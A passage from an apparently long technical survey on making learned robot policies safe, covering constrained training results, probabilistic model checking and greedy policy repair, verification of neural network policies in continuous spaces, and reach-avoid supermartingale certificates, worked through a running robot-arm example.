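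Most of these policies had learned by imitation, and two had further training that rewarded success. Those two were no safer than the rest, with violations in 22% and 24% of runs. Fan and colleagues suggest that such training and evaluation do not penalise a policy for reaching the goal unsafely.

One remedy was to train a policy called π0.5 to prefer safe runs to unsafe ones. The training used 607 pairs of successful runs, each pair with one safe and one unsafe run from the same starting position. On 200 new test runs, the share without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training attempts, while task success fell only from 99.5% to 98.7%. After training, about one run in eleven still broke a limit.

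Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used constrained training for a simulated home robot. (Their work is separate from SafeVLA-Bench, despite the name.) The robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both, in a collection of 150,000 generated indoor scenes. Each violation, such as getting stuck in a corner, hitting something it had seen earlier or touching a hot stove, added a cost of 1. They set the cost limit at 20% of what the same robot reached when trained only for task success.

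| Task | Training | Success | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | Task only | 82% | 12.4 |
| | Fixed penalty | 75% | 4.8 |
| | Lagrange multiplier | 87% | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | Task only | 91% | 7.1 |
| | Fixed penalty | 92% | 7.5 |
| | Lagrange multiplier | 93% | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | Task only | 61% | 43.4 |
| | Fixed penalty | 45% | 18.2 |
| | Lagrange multiplier | 64% | 8.1 |

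The multiplier cut safety costs by 81–95% compared with task-only training, without reducing success. In the pick-up task, the fixed penalty made no improvement, which supports the criticism of weights chosen by hand. The safer behavior also carried over to tasks that were practically impossible, where the constrained robot had an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the robot trained only on the task.

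The total cost fell from 12.0 after task-only training to 1.8 after constrained training, but the average cost of contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. The counts are small, so the increase may be chance. Still, Zhang and colleagues added all their violation types into one cost, which allows training to lower the total while raising the cost of one hazard.

Many runs also contain violations even when the average cost is below the limit. Tayal and Nambi repeated the comparison and counted only runs that reached the goal without any violation. In the navigation task, the constrained policy did so in 59% of 200 runs, at nearly the same average cost as Zhang and colleagues reported. In the fetching task and three other environments, it did so in 22% to 34% of runs. Their own method reached 32–68%. Tayal and Nambi were promoting a rival method, but their cost figures for the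 two shared tasks agree closely with those of Zhang and colleagues.

Both teams then changed the appearance of the simulated rooms without retraining the policy. Zhang and colleagues report these average costs:

| Test conditions | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1.85 | 0.37 | 8.98 |
| Different colours | 3.10 | 1.82 | 15.34 |
| Different lighting | 2.49 | 0.69 | 8.52 |
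| Different materials | 2.98 | 0.64 | 8.24 |
| All three | 3.21 | 0.41 | 12.50 |

The cost limit for finding an object was about 2.32. The policy met it under the original conditions and exceeded it under all four changed ones, by between 7% and 38%. The costs did stay far below those of robots without safety training, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise. But the policy exceeded the limit when the walls were a different colour, and a household robot will meet bigger changes than that.

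Tayal and Nambi found similar increases for the constrained policy, but their own policy was less sensitive. In navigation, its cost fell under every change, from 1.44 to between 0.77 and 1.17. For a small wheeled robot in a cluttered room, however, the cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7 when colour and lighting changed together.

Training conditions mattered as much as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its average cost in the full test rose from 1.9 to 5.0, and its success rate fell from 87% to 65%. During training, the constraint could not penalize the robot for hazards it never met.

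Developers are trying to widen that experience. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes constrained training inside a learned model that predicts future camera images and collision risk. A robot could practise in a much larger number of dangerous situations this way, but errors in the predictions would make the estimated cost wrong. *VLSA* (2025) instead adds a safety layer at run time, arguing that safety training leaves behaviour dependent on a model's probabilistic outputs.

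There is little evidence from real robots. Zhang and colleagues moved a policy from simulation to a two-armed robot. They describe its obstacle avoidance as consistent with the simulation and provide videos as support. Fan and colleagues judged videos of a small real arm and found 4 of its 26 successful runs unsafe, but they used the arm to test their safety measure, not safety training.

### How far the 2014 claim holds

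The sentence in the abstract can mean several things, and the evidence differs for each. If it means that training with several objectives provides no guarantee, it was correct in 2014, and Geibel and Wysotzki had said the same about their own method in 2005. Manganaris and colleagues made a similar judgement in 2026, saying that reward functions and demonstrations in general have so far failed to make learned policies trustworthy.

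If the claim means that policies trained with several objectives are often unsafe, the recent experiments support it much better than anything the abstract mentions. Constrained policies exceeded their limit when colours or lighting changed, and many of their runs included a violation even when the average cost was acceptable. Curcio and colleagues found that policies from safety-oriented learning also failed a statistical check on simpler machines. However, these results cover particular robots and training programs in simulation, and a better program might produce safer policies.

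The claim is wrong if it means that training with several objectives cannot produce a safe policy. The arm learns a policy with no collision risk when trained with a large enough weight, a ranking, or Geibel and Wysotzki's method. But the developer cannot know from the training alone that the arm has learned such a policy.

If "globally" means that the robot must meet its bound from every state, the arm fails however it learned, because from N it has only one action and a risk of 0.02. Repair that changes only the policy cannot help either. Fan and colleagues may have found a real case of this in a kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, where every successful run of every policy broke a limit. They caution that a safe way of doing the task may still exist. If it doesn't, the designer has to change the task, the robot or the limit.

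Safety training is still worth doing before an independent check because it makes the robot more likely to pass. But even a robot with half the permitted risk usually fails the test, which requires 2,995 clean runs. A developer who needs a bound of 0.001 should therefore train towards a much stricter limit and use another method to prove the bound.

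## Checking a finite model and repairing the policy

A computer can calculate a policy's risk if the robot's world is a finite MDP with known probabilities, whereas training can only lower the risk and tests can only estimate it. In 2014, Pathak, Metta and Tacchella proposed combining this calculation with automatic repair of the policy.

### One equation per state

Let p_s be the probability that the robot, starting from state s, ever reaches a harmful state. In the Markov chain that results from the policy and the MDP, three rules determine p_s:

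- p_s = 1 if s is itself harmful.
- p_s = 0 if no sequence of moves leads from s to a harmful state.
- Otherwise, p_s = Σ_s′ P(s, s′) · p_s′.

The last rule makes the risk in a state the average of the risks in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For the arm, the collision state has a risk of 1 and the goal has a risk of 0, which leaves two equations:

p_N = 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02

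p_F = q · p_N + (1 − q) · (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 · p_F)

Solving the second equation gives p_F = 0.02q / (0.9 + 0.1q), as before. With the learned q = 0.5, the risk is 0.0105, so the arm fails its main requirement.

The second rule makes the solution unique. Without it, the third rule would reduce to p_s = p_s for a robot that has parked and never moves again, and any number satisfies that equation.

Elimination works for a small system of equations, as above. For large ones, programs usually start with a risk of 0 everywhere except in the harmful states and apply the third rule repeatedly. For F, this gives 0, 0.01, 0.0105 and 0.010525 in the first four rounds, and the exact value is 0.010526. The result after k rounds is the probability of a collision within k moves, so the method also handles requirements with a time limit.

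The values approach the true risk from below, so stopping too early can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose that on each move a robot collides with probability one in ten million, finishes its task with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. Its true risk is 0.5. But the first round changes the estimate by only one in ten million, so a program that stops when changes fall below one in a million would report a risk of almost zero. A tool therefore also needs a guaranteed bound on its error.

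### What the tools do

A model checker is a program that sets up and solves these equations from a description of the system. Pathak's group used PRISM and MRMC, among others, and much recent work uses Storm. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three steps. First, the user describes the system in a modelling language or in Python, and the checker generates all the states the system can reach. The checker then simplifies the model and solves the equations to a stated precision. Finally, it can produce diagnostic information, such as the best policy, though this may take much longer.

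The example is a children's board game in which players must collect all the fruit before a raven arrives. The model has 90 states with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each, and around 22,500 in the full game, which has four kinds and four pieces of each. The user also has to keep the model finite, because a variable that counts upwards without limit would produce new states forever.

The checker can also calculate the best and worst results that any policy could achieve. In PRISM's robot tutorial, the query Pmax=? [ F "goal1" ] returns the highest possible probability of eventually reaching a goal on a grid. For the arm, the collision risk from F lies between 0 (always detour) and 0.02 (always direct). It makes sense to calculate the minimum risk before repairing a policy, because if the minimum is above the bound, no policy can meet it.

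### Checking a neural network through its outputs

For a small discrete problem, a policy can be a table with one row per state. A program can produce such a table from a neural network by running the network on every state. Gross and Spieker do this while they build the chain. Their program starts in the initial state, runs the network to get the action probabilities, and adds every state that an action with nonzero probability can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear, and Storm then checks the result.

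This works for a network of any size because the program uses only the network's outputs. The policy for Crazy Climber, for example, had two layers of 1,024 neurons. However, a policy must not have memory, and the states and actions must be discrete.

In Freeway, another of Gross and Spieker's games, a chicken has to cross a busy road. The learned policy got it across safely with probability 0.7. When they checked the MDP without the policy, the probability was 1, because some policy always gets the chicken across. A developer who checked only the environment would have learned that the task can be done safely, but not that the learned policy fails 30% of the time.

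Including the policy network makes checking a model much slower. Crazy Climber has 40,960 reachable states, and building and checking its model took 1,313 seconds with the network and 0.4 seconds without it. Solving the equations took a negligible part of this time, so most of it was probably spent running the network in each state. At about 32 milliseconds per state, a model with a million states would take around nine hours, though running the network on many states at once could reduce this.

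*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) later extended this approach to language models that choose the actions, and *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extended it to policies computed on noisy quantum hardware.

### Repair as an optimisation problem

If the policy fails the check, the developer can retrain it and hope for a better result, or repair it with a small change that is enough to pass. *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2011) defined repair as an optimisation problem. The user marks the probabilities that may change and chooses a measure of the change's size, typically a weighted sum of squares. The program then searches for the smallest change that makes the chain meet its PCTL requirement without adding or removing transitions.

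In the arm's chain, only q may change, because the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02 belong to the environment. If v is the change in q, the problem is to

minimise v² subject to 0.02(0.5 + v) / (0.9 + 0.1(0.5 + v)) ≤ 0.001 and 0 < 0.5 + v < 1

The solution is v = −0.455, which reduces q to about 0.045. A program that didn't distinguish the policy from the environment could "repair" the arm by lowering the chance of a collision at N from 0.02 to 0.001. The new chain would meet the requirement, but no policy could produce it.

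To illustrate how changes can be weighted, Bartocci and colleagues use a method for imitating a die by tossing a coin several times. Each face comes up with probability 1/6, but the requirement allows at most 1/8 for a 1. The program can meet it by biasing the tosses. If the penalty for biasing one toss is ten times that for another, the program keeps the first closer to fair and changes the second more. A robot's designer could use such weights to protect behaviour that the owner cares about.

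Some repairs are impossible. In another of their examples, the probability of reaching certain states is (8v² + 2) / (4v² + 3), which is never below 2/3, so no value of v can meet a requirement of at most 0.3. Impossible repairs are harder to recognise with larger formulas, because the optimiser searches only near its starting point. If it finds no solution there, the analyst has to try another starting point or prove that no repair exists.

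The main difficulty is the size of the formula. The arm's risk is a short fraction with one unknown. In a larger chain it is a ratio of two long polynomials, and the program has to derive the whole formula before it can optimise anything. Bartocci and colleagues measured this on a model of an attack on internet name servers, in which only one number could change:

| States | Time to derive the formula |
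|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 seconds |
| 1,237 | 16 seconds |
| 4,085 | 11 minutes |
| 14,992 | 8.8 hours |

The optimisation itself hardly slowed down as the model grew. But a stochastic robot policy has adjustable probabilities in every state, so even a small grid gives the formula thousands of unknowns. Pathak and colleagues report in their 2015 greedy repair paper that the 2011 method failed immediately in their experiments, even on very small systems.

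### The greedy algorithm

Their alternative avoids the formula altogether. It uses only the risk of each state under the current policy, which a model checker can calculate quickly, and improves the policy a little at a time:

1. Calculate the risk p_s of every state.
2. Stop if the risk of the starting state is within the bound.
3. Choose a state and shift some probability from riskier next states to less risky ones, so that the average risk after the next move falls.
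4. Stop if no state allows such a shift.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with the changed policy.

For the arm with q = 0.5, going direct leads to N, where the risk is 0.02. A detour leads to the goal or back to F, and the average risk after it is 0.1 × 0.0105, or about 0.001. The algorithm therefore shifts probability from the direct route to the detour. If it halves q each time, it proceeds as follows:

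| Round | q | Risk from F | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.0105 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0054 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.0027 | 4.11 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.0014 | 4.28 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.0007 | 4.36 |

The last round goes further than necessary. If the program goes back and makes a smaller change, it reaches q = 0.045, with a risk of 0.001 and an average of 4.32 steps. The optimisation found the same policy.

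In a larger model, the program has to choose which state to change first. One rule is to find the most probable path from the start to harm and work backwards from its end, because changing a state near the end can alter the risks on which a change to an earlier state was based. The version used in the experiments ranked states by their probability of reaching harm.

### Why each step lowers the risk

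Let p be the list of risks under the old policy, P the table of that policy's transition probabilities, and P′ the table after one repair. The old policy's risks satisfy p = Pp. The repair lowers the average risk after the next move in at least one state and leaves the other states unchanged, so no entry of P′p is higher than the corresponding entry of p, and at least one is lower.

P′p is the risk if the robot follows the new policy for one move and then returns to the old one. Probabilities are never negative, so multiplying both sides of the inequality by P′ again preserves it. The risk with two moves under the new policy is therefore no higher than with one, and the same holds for each additional move. As the number of moves grows, this risk approaches the risk of always following the new policy. The new policy therefore lowers the risk from at least one state without raising it from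 any other.

In the arm's first round, the risk from F is 0.0058 if the arm makes one move with q = 0.25 and then returns to q = 0.5, and 0.0054 if it follows the new policy throughout.

Conversely, Pathak and colleagues also prove that if no state allows a further shift, no other choice of probabilities gives a lower risk, as long as the same transitions remain possible. They state this for every kind of adjustable chain, but the result fails when one number controls the robot's choice in several places.

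Suppose two corridor junctions look identical to a robot, so it must go left with the same probability at both. A staircase lies to the left at the first junction and to the right at the second. The robot meets the first junction in 90% of its tasks and the second in the other 10%. If it goes left half the time, it falls in half of all tasks. Going left with probability 0.1 would reduce the overall risk to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. But this change raises the risk at the second junction from 0.5 to 0.9, so the algorithm rejects it and stops at 0.5.

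### The grid experiments

Pathak and colleagues tested the algorithm on the grid robot with the "fatal" cells, again with a bound of 0.001. They limited each attempt to 45 minutes. The robot could choose differently in every cell, so the problem with identical junctions didn't arise.

| States | Repairs between checks | Risk before | Risk after | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,305 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 2 seconds |
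| 16,385 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.001 | 24 seconds |
| 65,537 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.000 | 3 minutes |
| 262,145 | 1 | 0.168 | 0.101 | ran out of time |
| 262,145 | 20 | 0.168 | 0 | 3 minutes |
| 1,048,577 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.104 | ran out of time |
| 1,048,577 | 100 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 7 minutes |

On the smallest grid, the original policy led to a fatal cell in one run out of six. The repair took 77 steps and changed only 621 of the chain's 17,859 transitions, or about 3.5%.

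Changing the probabilities took a few milliseconds in total. Checking the model and choosing the next state to change took nearly all the time. On the largest grid, PRISM and MRMC were so slow that the program completed only three repairs in 45 minutes. Repairing many states between checks saves most of this time, but the program then works with outdated risks. On the grid with 262,145 states, it reduced the risk to 0, which was further than required.

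With about a million states, even this shortcut left the risk at 0.036, 36 times the target. The program stopped well before its time limit, and the paper doesn't explain why. A better policy probably existed, since repair reached the target on all the smaller grids.

Repair time depends on the number of repair steps as well as the number of states. The same program handled a model of an anonymous messaging protocol with 6.5 million states in about 11 minutes, because it needed only 16 repair steps. It reduced the probability in question from 0.589 to 0.332, slightly above the target of 0.323. Pathak and colleagues count this as a successful repair because the result is close to the target, but if the target were a safety limit, any result above it would be a failure.

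In the grid experiments, each transition also had its own adjustable probability. This suits a robot whose moves always succeed. If one action can lead to several places, as the arm's detour can, changing the probability of that action changes several transitions at once. The algorithm can still handle this, but each repair may require solving a small optimisation problem.

### Repair on robots

Before the greedy algorithm, the group had repaired a policy for an iCub reaching near obstacles. *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* used model checking to identify the unsafe behaviour in the learned policy. Checking and repair were fully automatic, and the paper suggests that they could in principle run alongside ordinary learning.

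Pathak and colleagues describe an early form of this repair in *Hierarchical Abstraction for Verifiable Learning*. A tool called COMICS produced a counterexample to a risk bound, which is a set of paths to harm whose total probability exceeds the bound. For the arm, the single path from F through N to a collision is enough, since its probability is 0.01. The repair then made the choices along these paths less likely. This required conditions such as the absence of loops, which would rule out even the arm, because a failed detour returns it to F.

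*Evaluating probabilistic model checking tools for verification of robot control policies* (Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, 2016) compares COMICS, MRMC and PRISM on real and simulated robots that navigated, reached for objects and handled them. The choice of tool matters for repair because the repair program may call the checker dozens of times for one policy. In their work on the learn-verify-repair approach, Pathak and colleagues also tested repair after a user had adjusted the robot's behaviour at home.

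Instead of changing the action probabilities, a developer can change the rewards or the learned value estimates. In *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics*, Pathak and colleagues suggest using counterexamples to do this, so that further learning leads to safer behaviour. For instance, if the arm's counterexample runs through N, the program could lower the value of going direct from F. The developer then has to check the new policy.

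The smallest successful repair may also help explain a failure, since an engineer could use it to see which decisions caused it. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes work by Kobialka and colleagues that looks for the smallest policy change needed to reach desirable states with high probability.

### Checking again after every change

The grid robot's repaired policy is a table, so the robot can use the new rows directly. If the policy is a neural network, the developer can either override it in the repaired states or change its weights. Changing the weights to correct one state can also alter the actions in others.

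In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave a large language model the description of an MDP and a PCTL requirement, and the language model wrote all the weights of a small policy network directly, without training it. Storm then checked the policy. If the policy failed, the language model received the calculated probability and some of the network's actions, and edited the weights. The first version of the policy reached the best possible probability in all 18 runs, which covered two language models and three environments.

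All six runs ended with a policy that met a harder requirement, which involved keeping a reserve of fuel. In one run, the language model first edited the network to match a list of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4% of the listed states, but the policy no longer met the requirement. One round of feedback from Storm corrected this. The percentage counts every state equally, but the risk depends on which states the robot visits and what happens there, so a single wrong action at the start could make the robot fail every time.

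Gross also tried six policies written for two transport jobs on a task with three. All six had passed the check for two jobs, but only four completed the new task with probability 1. The result of a check applies only to the model that was checked, even when a new task looks like a small extension of the old one.

### Repairs that these methods cannot find

The 2011 and 2015 methods can make a dangerous transition rare but cannot delete it. They could reduce the arm's q to one in a million, but they could not make the arm always detour. *Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert and colleagues, 2019) extends repair to adding and deleting transitions. The number of candidates then doubles with each independent yes-or-no choice, so 30 choices give about a billion chains. In a slightly extended version of the problem, even deciding whether any candidate meets the requirement is NP-complete, so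 no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Češka and colleagues use counterexamples to shorten the search. If a small part of one candidate is enough to break the bound, every other candidate containing that part also breaks it, so the program can reject them all. Their other method groups many candidates into one MDP and calculates the lowest and highest risk for the group. If the lowest risk is above the bound, the method discards the whole group. If the bound lies between the two, it splits the group and repeats the calculation on each part.

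The search is easier when the robot can choose its action in each state separately, because querying the checker for the minimum risk then directly produces a safest policy. For the arm, that policy always detours.

Some tasks need a policy that takes elapsed time into account. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) proves that such a policy can be more likely to reach its goal than any equally safe policy that depends only on the current state. The difference in probability can be arbitrarily close to 1.

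The paper's three-state example can be pictured as a robot pulling at a jammed drawer. Each pull leaves the drawer stuck with probability 0.9, opens it with probability 0.0998 and breaks something with probability 0.0002. The robot can also wait. If it has no memory and ever pulls, it will keep trying until the drawer opens or something breaks, and the risk of breakage is 0.0002/0.1 = 0.002. Pulling less often delays the outcome but doesn't change this risk. With a bound of 0.001, the only acceptable policy without memory is never to pull, so the drawer never opens.

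A robot that gives up after six pulls opens the drawer with probability 0.47 and breaks something with probability 0.0009, which is within the bound. The greedy algorithm cannot find this policy because pulling and waiting both lead to an average risk of 0.002, so it does not shift probability from one to the other. The developer would first have to add the number of pulls to the state, which turns the one state with a stuck drawer into seven.

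### What repair does to the task

Repair makes the arm's task 37% longer. The result is still the fastest memoryless policy that meets the bound, because the arm has only one number to adjust. In larger tasks, the algorithm may slow the robot more than it has to. Suppose the robot passes two obstacles, each of which adds a risk of 0.001, and the total risk may be at most 0.001. Avoiding the first obstacle adds two seconds to the task, and avoiding the second adds twenty. The greedy algorithm compares only the risks, which are equal, so it could avoid the second.

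Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that greedy repair can take rewards into account "only heuristically in a quite restricted manner". The program can favour small changes to the probabilities, but a small change can lose a lot of reward if it affects an action the robot takes very often. The grid results give the risk before and after repair, but not how long the repaired robot took to reach its goal. Since repair never deletes a transition, a robot that could always still reach the goal before repair can do so afterwards, but it may take a very long time.

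A developer can guard against this by checking a second requirement after repair, such as a 95% probability of reaching the goal within 20 steps. If the repaired policy fails it, the algorithm cannot trade the two requirements off against each other.

If the MDP is finite and its probabilities are known, the developer can solve the constrained MDP exactly to find the fastest policy that meets the bound, without using repair. Repair is more attractive when the learned policy contains something the reward leaves out, such as a way of moving that the robot copied from its owner. A new optimum could discard that behavior, while repair is designed to keep the policy close to what the robot has learned.

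### Where the probabilities come from

Model checking needs the transition probabilities in advance, because every equation contains them. The group objects to planning methods and constrained MDPs for this same requirement. *Hierarchical Abstraction for Verifiable Learning* calls the group's verification "model-free", which presumably means that nobody has to write the probabilities by hand. A program can estimate them by counting outcomes in a simulator. If the arm collides 20 of the 1,000 times it reaches N, the estimate is 0.02, and any error in it carries over into the calculated risk.

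A program for constrained MDPs can use these estimates just as well as repair can, so the need for probabilities is no reason to prefer repair to exact planning. Unlike both methods, ordinary reinforcement learning can improve a policy without a model, but it cannot calculate the policy's risk.

### From a real robot to a finite list

The state-space restrictions mentioned in the 2014 abstract are severe for a robot arm. An arm with seven joints, each with 36 possible positions, has about 78 billion configurations, roughly 75,000 times as many states as the largest grid in the repair experiments. Adding a person who can stand in any of 100 places multiplies this number by 100, and the model still leaves out speeds and other objects.

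The checker only needs to cover the states that the policy can reach, which may be far fewer than all possible states. This helps less with a softmax policy, which gives every action a nonzero probability. The iCub's hand-designed arm movements keep the model small, but they limit the robot to learning combinations of those movements.

Larger cells also reduce the number of states, but they treat different situations as the same. Suppose N covers every position within 10 cm of the obstacle. The chance of a collision is 0.04 in the nearer half of this region and 0 in the farther half. If the arm enters both halves equally often, counting collisions gives the 0.02 in the model.

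That number depends on the policy that produced the data, and repair changes the policy. If the repaired arm goes direct less often but always enters the nearer half, its chance of a collision at N is 0.04. The model would still give a risk of 0.001 at q = 0.045, but the real risk would be about 0.002. The developer would have to collect new data with the repaired policy, estimate the probabilities again and repeat the check. Smaller cells reduce the error but increase the number of states.

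## Proofs for neural network policies in continuous spaces

A robot arm's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so a proof about it has to cover infinitely many states with a finite amount of computing. Researchers have tried three approaches: bounding what the network can output over a whole region of inputs, grouping states into regions and bounding the probabilities of moving between them, and searching for a certificate, which is a function over states whose properties imply a bound on the probability of harm. These methods generally need the network's weights, whereas Gross and Spieker could build their finite models from the network's outputs alone.

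### Checking a single decision

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that measures distances with a laser scanner and can go forward, left or right. The robot must not go forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. The analyst describes this situation as a range for each sensor reading, wide enough to allow for noise. A program called a neural network verifier then tries to prove that, for every input in those ranges, the network scores left or right above forward.

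The simplest verifiers compute the ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose two neurons both output the input x, and the last layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but if x is between 0 and 1, so is each neuron, and the calculation allows any result from −1 to 1. If safety requires a result below 0.6, the check fails. Splitting the input range at 0.5 gives a result range from −0.5 to 0.5 for each half, so the check passes.

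Verifying a larger network can take a huge number of splits. Most networks in this research use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. Once the verifier has fixed which neurons are positive, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve. But two layers of 64 neurons have 2^128 combinations of positive and non-positive neurons, and although most of these cannot occur in a small region, exact checking is NP-hard. Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on several learned policies and found that approximate bounding methods handled a growing number of checks better than exact solvers.

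Some tools map all the inputs for which a network chooses the wrong action, so developers can see where to collect more training data. For an aircraft collision avoidance task, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

Passing such a check at every step doesn't make a whole run safe. Suppose a verifier proves that a cart obeys a rule never to accelerate within one metre of a wall. If the cart reaches that distance at 3 m/s and can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 2.25 metres to stop, so it hits the wall. It needed to brake earlier, where the rule didn't apply. Similarly, the arm does no harm in the step from F to N, but at N it has only one action left.

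For a softmax policy, the verifier can only bound an action's probability, and small probabilities accumulate over many steps. If the bound is 0.001 per step, the chance that the robot takes the action at least once in 200 steps can be as high as 18%.

### Grouping states into regions

To cover whole runs, a program can divide the continuous space into regions and treat each region as one state of a finite model. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual construction, which picks a representative point in each region and computes the probability of moving from there to every other region. Other points in the region have slightly different probabilities, so an interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability.

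Bacci and Parker developed such a model for stochastic neural network policies with a finite set of actions. It covers a fixed number of steps, k, and their program builds it as follows:

1. It begins with the region of possible starting states.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest and highest output that the network can give anywhere in the region, using an optimiser that handles the ReLU neurons exactly. It converts these outputs into lower and upper probabilities.
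3. If any action's probability varies too much within the region, it cuts the region in two and goes back to step 2 for each piece.
4. For each piece and action, it computes a region that contains every state the robot could reach next. If this region overlaps the unsafe states at all, it counts as unsafe.
5. It repeats this for the new regions until it has covered k steps.

The conversion in step 2 combines the most favourable outputs for an action. If the output for action j is at most u_j, and the output for each other action i is at least l_i, the probability of j is at most

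exp(u_j) / (exp(u_j) + Σ_{i≠j} exp(l_i))

Suppose F now stands for a region of arm positions, and the network's outputs for "direct" and "detour" both lie between −0.1 and 0.1 throughout it. Then q, the probability of going direct, lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The formula for the arm's risk gives 0.0095 at the lower end and 0.0115 at the upper end, so the proved upper bound is 0.0115.

To choose a cut in step 3, the program samples 1,000 states from the region, runs the network on each and looks for the line that best separates states with a high probability of an action from states with a low one. The region is refined this way because a safe robot can fail verification if the model is too coarse. If the arm's true q is never above 0.04, its risk is at most 0.0009. But if the calculation only shows that q is at most 0.06, the model gives a risk of 0.0013, and the arm fails its bound of 0.001.

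A model checker then works backwards from the last step. In every region, it assumes the worst piece and the worst probabilities that the intervals allow:

risk with k steps left = max Σ (probability of next region) × (its risk with k − 1 steps left)

The result is never below the true risk of any state in the region. Bacci and Parker tested the method on three simulated tasks, with policies that had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The lowest bounds they proved were:

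| Task | State variables | Steps | Bound on risk | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, small range of starts | 2 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep a ball bouncing, large range of starts | 2 | 20 | 0 | 33 |
| Follow a car without hitting it | 4 | 7 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Balance a pendulum | 2 | 6 | 0.057 | 69 |

These were typically the longest horizons the program could finish within three hours. Building the model took much more time than solving it.

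The bound also depends on the shape of the regions. For the ball with the large range of starts, octagons gave a bound of 0, while rectangles gave 0.63 in about the same time. The policy was the same, so the higher bound is due only to the coarser model. Refining the regions further can lower the bound but takes longer. In the car task, octagons with a loose limit on the variation in step 3 gave a bound of 0.12 in 52 minutes, and a tighter limit reduced it to 0.031 in 152 minutes. Even the tighter limit let an action's probability vary by up to 0.33 within a region.

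### Abstraction when the environment is random

In the three tasks above, only the policy is random, and the ball, cars and pendulum respond to each action in exactly one way. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) covers the opposite case, in which random disturbances move the robot and the program has to bound where they can push it. Giving each region its own probability interval loses information here. Suppose a gust of wind puts a drone into one of two unsafe regions with a total probability of 0.1, but the exact split depends on where the drone was. Each region then gets an interval from 0 to 0.1, and a solver that takes the upper limit for both gets a total of 0.2. Also bounding the combined probability of groups of regions restores the limit of 0.1.

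*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, AAAI 2026) verified deterministic neural policies in random environments, with no limit on the number of steps. The states consist of integers, so the state spaces are finite, but they are too large to list.

Their program groups states by whether they satisfy certain conditions, such as x + y ≤ 1. It starts with one condition, which separates unsafe states from all others. It computes the highest risk in this coarse model and stops if that is within the bound. Otherwise, it takes the most probable paths to harm and checks whether the real policy could follow them. If it can't, the program adds conditions to separate states it had wrongly grouped together, and tries again. If the real policy can follow enough of these paths, this proves that the policy breaks the bound.

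Unlike Bacci and Parker's method, this one gives a lower limit on the risk as well as an upper one. Vinzent and colleagues applied it to 32 policies for stacking blocks that sometimes fall, sliding numbered tiles and delivering packages that a truck may drop. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The program finished for 16 of the 32 policies within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

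Ten of those 16 policies had a risk of at least 95% from the worst starting state. For the other six, the risk was between 17% and 41%. The safest stacked four blocks with a network of 64 neurons per layer, and the method took about two hours to show that its risk was between 17% and 19%. So the method worked for half the policies, but none of those came close to meeting a risk bound of 0.001. General model checkers did much worse when given the network as part of the model. Storm solved one of the 32 cases, and the other tools solved none.

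### A function that proves a bound

A certificate doesn't require a finite model of the robot's movements. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, point out that errors in finite models accumulate at every step, so the models have to grow with the time they cover. Their certificate has no time limit and proves that a robot reaches a target with probability at least p without entering an unsafe state first.

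They call it a reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. The certificate is a continuous function V that gives every state a number of at least 0 and meets three conditions:

- In every starting state, V is at most 1.
- In every unsafe state, V is at least L = 1/(1 − p).
- In every other state outside the target where V is below L, the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its present value by at least ε, a fixed number above 0.

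For a collision risk of at most 0.001, p is 0.999 and L is 1,000. The bound follows in a few steps. Follow the robot until it reaches the target or V reaches L, and then stop the clock. The expected value of V never rises, so it is still at most 1 at that moment. Let x be the probability that V reaches L. Since V is never negative, its expected value is at least xL. Therefore xL ≤ 1, and

x ≤ 1/L = 1 − p

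V must reach L for the robot to enter an unsafe state, so its risk of doing so is also at most 1 − p. This bound follows from Ville's inequality, which the N-SCORE test for comparing two policies also uses.

The third condition also ensures that, with probability 1, either the robot reaches the target or V reaches L, because V is never negative and so cannot keep falling by ε on average forever. V reaches L with probability at most 1 − p, so the robot reaches the target with probability at least p.

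### The arm's collision probabilities as a certificate

For the arm with the learned q = 0.5, the collision probabilities from the previous section already form such a function, apart from the strict decrease by ε. Dividing them all by the risk at F makes the starting value 1:

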